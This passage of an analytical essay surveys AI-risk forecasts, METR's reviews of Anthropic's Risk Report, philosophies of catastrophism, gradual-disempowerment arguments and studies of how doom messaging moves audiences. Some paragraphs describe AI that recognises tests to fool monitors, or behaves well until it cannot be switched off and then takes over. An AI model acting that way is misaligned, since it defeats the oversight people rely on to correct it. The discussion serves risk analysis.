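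The group has also checked *AI 2027* against events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. Kokotajlo was struck that three extrapolations, based on task length, coding speed and company revenue, gave nearly the same date for fully automated coding. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and he and his co-authors concede they might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views.

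The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AGI will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

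They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the increase was due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

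Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. A true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not have surprised METR. Lifland and his colleagues said that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. Predicting a near date can thus leave people less time to check the reasons for the prediction.

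### Judging the models that exist

A company that wants to know whether its current models are safe enough to use needs a more limited estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful goals, into eight claims rather than trying to predict how history will end. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent the worst harm from other kinds of misalignment.

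METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any redactions.

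This way of reasoning avoids several of the errors above. It covers particular models at a particular date, does not need a vivid story, and allows for harms of different sizes. People can also test some of its claims, for instance by hiding a harmful goal in a model and checking whether the monitors detect it.

But an argument built on several layers of protection is still a chain, and it can make a risk look too small. Suppose testing and monitoring each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but they could both miss it as often as one time in ten if the model can tell when people are watching and so fools both. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

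The reassurance is also temporary. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, and METR thinks they are improving faster than before. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A person could accept both reviews and still have a high p(doom), because the reviews assess existing models rather than the ones that may come later, which p(doom) concerns.

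### Predicting doom in order to prevent it

Some philosophers defend the apocalyptic form as a method for making decisions. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that people should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss. He reasoned that evolution happens in small steps, so life can survive the mistakes, whereas modern technology brings large changes whose effects nobody can foresee. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives but have no right to gamble with humanity's existence for the sake of improvements it could do without. Jonas also thought fear was informative, because people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it.

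He anticipated the complaint that such prophets keep being wrong. They warn of an event to prevent it, and he thought it would be deeply unjust to mock them because it didn't happen.

Jonas's rule is for choosing which forecast to act on when people cannot tell which is right, so it gives no reason to raise the estimate of risk itself. The rule becomes hard to apply when people predict disaster from every option. A ban on advanced AI might prevent extinction, but someone could also predict that enforcing it would require a permanent world tyranny. The rule also needs some minimum probability, or else anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome could veto any new technology, as in a version of Pascal's mugging with a threat in place of a reward.

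The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy took Jonas's idea further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened doomsaying", 2002). He thinks people often know that a catastrophe is possible but do not believe it. They picture the future as a set of branching paths, and once they have avoided a disaster, it seems never to have been a real possibility. Dupuy recommends picturing the future as a single fixed line with the catastrophe already on it, and asking what people would do now if they believed that.

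If people believe a prediction of catastrophe and act on it, the catastrophe does not happen and the prediction turns out to be false. In the Bible, Jonah is angry for this reason when the people of Nineveh repent and God spares their city. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that the prediction should be frightening and credible enough to make people prevent the disaster, while some chance remains that it will happen by accident. He finds this pattern in nuclear deterrence, where leaders stay careful partly because a war could start by mistake. Deterrence also shows that the method works only as long as the accident never happens.

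Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds a similar combination in public debate about climate change and AI, where speakers present catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable if people act now. Mascareño argues that this script gives the present moral importance, makes political action seem legitimate and attracts resources. It can also oversimplify causes, obscure other possible futures and encourage rituals in place of explanations.

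A forecaster can remove the contradiction by making the prediction conditional, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title leaves open how likely anyone is to build it, so readers can estimate that probability separately from the probability that it would kill everyone. Dupuy's method discourages such estimates, because someone who has decided to treat the disaster as certain cannot also honestly give it a 10% chance.

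## Can the hopes and the dangers be stated without a turning point?

Even a conditional prediction like Yudkowsky and Soares's contains a turning point, the moment when somebody builds a superintelligence. A gradual account instead describes a good or bad future that arrives through many small changes. One way to test whether a hope or a fear depends on a turning point is to retell it as a gradual account and see whether it is still as convincing.

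### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI's effects as gradual. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

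People often speak of progress in AI as one thing, but Narayanan and Kapoor divide it into four stages:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products.
- Adoption happens when a person or a firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which can require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

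Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in the methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Products take time to develop because practice in the real world is slower than in a simulation. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and correction, because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

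Concerns about safety also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had made.

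Diffusion can take the longest. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and retrained their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the largest economic effects of AI will take decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They expect people to move into work that machines do not yet do, including a lot of specifying and supervising what the machines do. They also accept most of the dangers, and they give more weight to job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, because people can cause these by using AI for ordinary selfish purposes.

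Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a misaligned machine would cause a catastrophe. They argue that nobody would give a system great responsibility before it had done well in smaller jobs, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. This reasoning fails if a machine can behave well in small jobs in order to get large ones. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly by using other AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence of how a machine will behave later, so the two sides disagree about whether the last increase in a machine's power would be like the earlier ones.

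### The policies that follow

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build "resilience", the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Many of their measures, such as early-warning systems, compulsory accident reports and whistleblower protection, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They oppose "nonproliferation", attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They argue that the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and that if thousands of products depended on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all.

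They also favour competition and openly released models, though they acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who expects a sudden takeover would instead want development limited to a few closely monitored developers. Some policies therefore depend heavily on whether one expects a turning point, while others hardly depend on it at all.

Slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use a new tool without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. For protection, they rely on defenders using AI to find weaknesses first, and on later obstacles such as checks on orders of synthetic genetic material. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the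 American government is bad at the patient work resilience requires. Their original essay also leaves out military AI, where competition may push governments to skip the kind of precautions that slow adoption in hospitals.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the gradual harms to threaten humanity's existence, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks they could. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" route to catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

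| Step | Decisive route | Accumulative route |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| Spread | Into nearly every important system, quickly | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Growth | Each resource the machine gains helps it gain more | Separate harms worsen one another |
| Correction | Nobody can stop the process | Institutions slowly lose their ability to recover |
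| End | Abrupt extinction or permanent ruin | A triggering event brings irreversible collapse |

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

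Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "the tipping point", so her account does contain a turning point, but it comes at the end of a long decline and does not depend on any leap in the technology. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100 units, and this capacity falls by 3% a year. After 22 years its capacity would be 51 units, so it could still survive a shock of 50. A year later the same shock would cause a collapse. A gradual cause can thus have a sudden effect, and people who looked only at the final event would misunderstand why it happened.

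The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years.

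To prevent accumulative catastrophes, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She would keep centralised control for the most advanced AI. An advantage of her approach is that work on present harms, such as disinformation, also counts as work on existential risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

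*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger that needs neither a cyberattack nor a power-seeking machine. It starts by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but Kulveit and his co-authors think a less visible reason is more important, which is that these systems have always needed people to function.

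People are both the economy's workers and its customers. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it with money they earned by working. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, people would no longer earn that money, and firms would have more reason to serve whoever or whatever had it. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions out of principle could lose to one that did not.

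Culture has needed people to create ideas and pass them on. Some harmful ideas have spread widely, but an idea that destroyed every community that held it would die out with those communities. AI systems could keep such an idea alive without human believers. A small early case is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

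Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. States that rely on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, and a state that relied on taxes from AI companies, with automated police and administrators, would have even less. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems what to do and how to write it into law.

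Kulveit and colleagues argue that using the systems people still controlled to regain control of the others could backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising to protect their position.

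The process could stop at different points. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking share of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Stories that end in either utopia or catastrophe tend to leave out middling outcomes like relative disempowerment.

No single event divides the good years from the bad ones, but the paper's account still includes two abrupt changes. In an economic model it illustrates, wages rise in the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. The paper also describes people's loss of influence as effectively irreversible, so there must be a point after which they cannot win it back, even if nobody notices passing it.

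The argument requires no leap in AI's abilities, but it assumes that AI will eventually do almost everything people do, and do it better. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption because they expect people to keep finding work that machines do not do. If they are right, employers and governments will go on needing people. Otherwise, slow diffusion would delay disempowerment without preventing it.

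### Would people simply let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both of these gradual catastrophes unfold too smoothly. He complains that the people in them are passive onlookers, and that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include only feedback that makes things worse, leaving out the feedback that would slow AI down.

Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could redirect events. People react to their beliefs about a technology, true or not, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. They also organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did when they attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes or friendships depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or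 independence because of it. He doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's model allows for partial recoveries, and in her account citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues explain why they think an automated police force could prevent a revolution. But Jedlička is right that neither paper examines how likely resistance is to succeed. His own examples don't settle that question, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived.

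Jedlička adds a turning point of his own, without showing that the gradual accounts secretly depend on one. He calls it a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity, whether or not it ever comes. They might ban AI, go to war over it or hurry to build it. He thinks describing AI as either salvation or extinction makes such a reaction more likely. On this view, a story about a turning point can help produce one even if the technology improves smoothly.

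He presents this as a possibility, not a forecast. He writes that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them, and he also does not rule out an attempted takeover by AI.

### Protopia

Hope can also be gradual. The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "protopia" in 2011 for a future that is slightly better each year but never perfect. Kelly thinks utopia is impossible because every solution brings new problems, just as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity. He expects AI, as the most powerful technology yet, to cause the greatest problems people have ever had.

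Kelly (2014) argues in *The Technium* that technology can improve things even if it creates nearly as many problems as it solves, because it also gives people new choices. The owner of the first stone hammer could use it to build a shelter or to kill someone, a choice that did not exist before the hammer. Kelly considers the extra choice good in itself, and thinks it tips the balance very slightly towards progress.

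Small gains add up if they continue. At 1% a year, things become 2.7 times as good in a century, and at 2% they become more than seven times as good. Kelly concludes that people can reach abundance without a singularity. He adds that the compounding works only if no "catastrophic discontinuity", such as a nuclear world war, interrupts it. Suppose there were also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that destroyed everything for good. The expected value would change each year by a factor of

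1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999

so the risk would slightly more than cancel the gain. Someone who hopes for gradual progress therefore has as much reason to prevent sudden disasters as someone who hopes for utopia.

Kelly does not specify what the 1% measures, and he says that a difference so small is visible only in retrospect. That makes protopia hard to distinguish from relative disempowerment while it is happening. In both, people have better medicine and more entertainment every year, but in protopia they still decide what happens next. This is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

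### The slow view in 2026

AI's recent achievements in mathematics, such as the Navier–Stokes solution that Alexander reported, have come much faster than a decades-long timetable might suggest.

The proofs do not refute the claim that diffusion is slow. Mathematics is an unusually easy subject to speed up, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to recruit patients or build a factory. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would far surpass humans at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and they named two at which it would not meaningfully outperform trained people:

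- Forecasting world events, such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the remaining error comes from chance, so trained people are already close to the limit.
- Persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to tests in which being persuaded costs people almost nothing, such as one that asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly.

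They offer such predictions so that people can check whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. A clear win for AI at either task would count against their view.

AI's growing role in AI research is a more serious challenge, because it could start Good's runaway process. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported in May that the leading companies were close to automating their research cycle, with humans still involved but each cycle getting shorter. Five months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that AI research could speed up dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing anything unusual, especially at first.

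Narayanan (2026) now states the condition openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, he said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through machines that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

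The wider economy still fits the slow view. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in an ordinary, even boring way.

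These national averages can hide large changes in small occupations, such as translation, where many people have already lost work. They also give little information about how intensively people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Good employment figures don't favour Narayanan and Kapoor over Kulveit's group either, since wages also rise at first in the model of disempowerment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The figures are evidence against the view that mass unemployment would have arrived by now, but much weaker evidence against the view that it will come later.

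### Which claims survive?

The table applies the test to the main hopes and fears.

| Claim | Does it keep its force without a turning point? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People could lose influence over the economy and government | Yes | AI that replaces most human work, and institutions that then stop serving people |
| Criminals and governments could do great harm with AI | Yes | Capable tools and weak defences |
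| AI could make most people healthier and richer | Yes | Wide adoption, fair access and no great catastrophe |
| Many smaller harms could end in collapse | Partly | A long decline, then a shock |
| AI could seize control before anyone could respond | No | A sudden loss of the ability to correct it |
| AI could end disease and scarcity within a few years | No | Very fast research, construction and adoption |

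A takeover could be sudden even if the machine's abilities had grown gradually over years. The machine could behave well as long as people could still switch it off, then change its behaviour once they couldn't. Gradual progress gives researchers more time to discover such a plan, but it does not guarantee small, survivable failures to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if those failures don't occur, but Narayanan and Kapoor rely on them in their argument about earning trust in small jobs.

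The hope of immediate abundance loses more without a turning point. Most of the benefits Amodei describes could arrive over fifty years instead of ten and still be among the best things that ever happened. But Bostrom's argument that people now alive should accept a large risk of extinction depends on their living long enough to receive centuries of extra life. If medicine increased the average person's remaining 40 years of life by 1% a year, that figure would take 70 years to double, and most people now alive would be dead by then.

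## What do messages of doom and salvation do to those who hear them?

An account of gradual danger from AI may be easier to defend than one of sudden danger, but people who want to warn the public also need to know which kind will move an audience. Some critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Some campaigners who believe in the danger think such talk frightens people without getting them to act. Researchers have tested both ideas since 2024, but they have paid much less attention to the effects of promising salvation.

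### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Most participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about AI's present harms, and another only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

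Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected these ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
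|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
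| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear to be supported even if the headlines had no effect.

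The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 of every hundred readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. There was little sign that the headlines also distracted people from present harms. Only one rating of those harms fell, and it didn't fall again in the larger June experiment. The February result is weak evidence that reading about one danger makes AI look more dangerous in general. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

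This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries within minutes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, and very little evidence about the effect on institutions. Even if people can worry about two risks at once, newspapers have limited space and regulators have fixed budgets, so attention to one risk can leave less for another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

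### Can one session change people's minds?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes people's opinions. Between January and May 2026, they surveyed 718 Americans who read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, with or without such language. The language made little difference to their opinions.

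A separate "Doomsday" group of 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Participants answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect.

The readers came to judge AI's overall impact on society more harshly (Bayes factor about 147,000) and lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). On some other questions, including how much blame users and developers deserve for harm and whether AI will replace human workers, the evidence favoured no change.

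The result was inconclusive on whether humans will lose control of AI, the belief one might expect a doomsday text to influence most. A flaw in the design may explain this. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked about loss of control and safety testing with different statements before and after the reading, so part of any change in the answers could come from the different statements. The result on society's overall prospects is firmer because that question stayed the same.

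A huge Bayes factor also indicates strong evidence that opinions moved, but it doesn't measure how far they moved. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, not with the people who read neutral articles, so some of the gloom may have come from spending over half an hour thinking about AI.

The Doomsday readers also seemed to use more human terms for AI when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. The evidence is weak by the usual conventions, with a Bayes factor of 2.7, though Hou and colleagues call it strong.

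In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. He talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after.

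For the main question, respondents estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% for a similar question without that assumption.

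The jump in the median makes the event look more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The survey's answer bands were wide, so a modest shift was enough to move the median into the next band. The mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more use of the counterarguments, for example that models trained on human writing might understand human goals better. Experts had probably also heard most of Soares's arguments before. Two experts are too few to support either explanation.

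Soares spoke at the event and co-wrote the study, and he leads an institute that campaigns on the subject. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They answered the second survey on the spot, when some may have felt they ought to have been persuaded. The event shows that an hour of argument can shift a willing audience's views, but not how long the change lasted.

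### Which messages would people act on?

People can come to think a danger is greater and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would get people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk.

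They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question displayed four of the messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 such questions, so each message came up about three times per person. One simple way to score a message is

(times people picked it as best − times people picked it as worst) / times it appeared

Jobs was the top-ranked theme, followed by children. Messages about children were also the most consistent, since all three did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

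The method measures only relative appeal. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must come last even if all six would move people to act. Suppose a message about jobs would get 12% of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10%. The extinction message could lose most of the comparisons and still be nearly as useful to a campaign. The test also recorded what people found compelling in a survey, not whether they acted on it.

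In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So although the jobs theme won the comparison, it might not be the best at producing political action.

All four authors work in or close to campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people on AI risk, one is at the campaign agency Blue State, and one is at a think tank. They therefore have a professional interest in finding that the right message matters. But they also believe in the danger of extinction and write that early warnings about it moved them to act, so they would not naturally have wanted this ranking.

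Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor showing of extinction:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
- People engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has any experience of an AI takeover.

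The lack of a personal connection fits their results better than the avoidance of death does, since a parent can picture the death of a child much more easily than the end of the species. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. Focus group participants repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and children were among the strongest themes.

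The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, because Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that did mobilise the public. They argue that viewers in 1983 already knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. On this view, a warning of total destruction can work if the audience has already seen destruction on a smaller scale.

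### When people expect the end to be good

All these messages concern only catastrophe, whereas in the religious accounts a better world follows it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, come closest to testing how the hope and the fear work together. They used six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire on beliefs about the end of the world, then gave it to 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

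Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues separated five dimensions of belief. They also asked each participant about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe they thought the risk was, how far they would tolerate it, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions: spending 10% of American GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

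The table combines the results as reported in Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Dimension | What it measures | How people with high scores responded |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw global risks as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether human actions will cause it | Saw global risks as more severe |
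| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence they themselves have over it | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good or bad | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

Nearly 29% of participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect the end to have divine causes and a good outcome. People without a religion scored low on both beliefs, but agreed about as much as everyone else that humans could cause it.

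The result for emotional valence puzzled the researchers. People who look forward to the end might reasonably tolerate the risks that lead to it, but they should then have little interest in drastic measures to stop those risks. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and belief in conspiracies.

The measures themselves may explain part of this result. Martial law and the overthrow of the social order would do much to end the present world. Someone who thinks that a better world has to replace a corrupt one could welcome such upheaval whatever its effect on pandemics or AI. Separate results for each action would help test this explanation, because spending 10% of GDP is expensive but not revolutionary. Some participants may also have tended to agree with whatever a question proposed.

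Billet suggested to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people can tolerate threats that distress others because they believe they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards. Similarly, PsyPost describes five studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul found end-of-the-world scenarios easier to accept than others did. Some people hope that uploading will make them immortal, and it would be worth knowing whether that hope is equally calming.

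Beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate. Those figures are substantial for a survey of attitudes, though other things account for most of the differences. The study is correlational, so the beliefs may not have caused the responses. An anxious person, for example, might both expect the end soon and judge risks to be more severe. The researchers controlled for neuroticism, but they couldn't control for every such trait.

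There is also little evidence about AI in particular. Only about 280 people would have answered about technological risk, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The questionnaire covered any kind of end of the world, from the Last Judgement to a comet, so few participants can have had Kurzweil's paradise in mind. If the pattern did carry over to AI, people who expect a wonderful future after a dangerous transition would be more willing than others to run the risk, and also more open to emergency measures.

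The evidence on religious beliefs about the end of the world and attitudes to the climate is mixed, according to *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*. The paper cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as outright destruction. Campaigners who warn such an audience of an "apocalypse" may be misunderstood.

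### The warnings of September 2026

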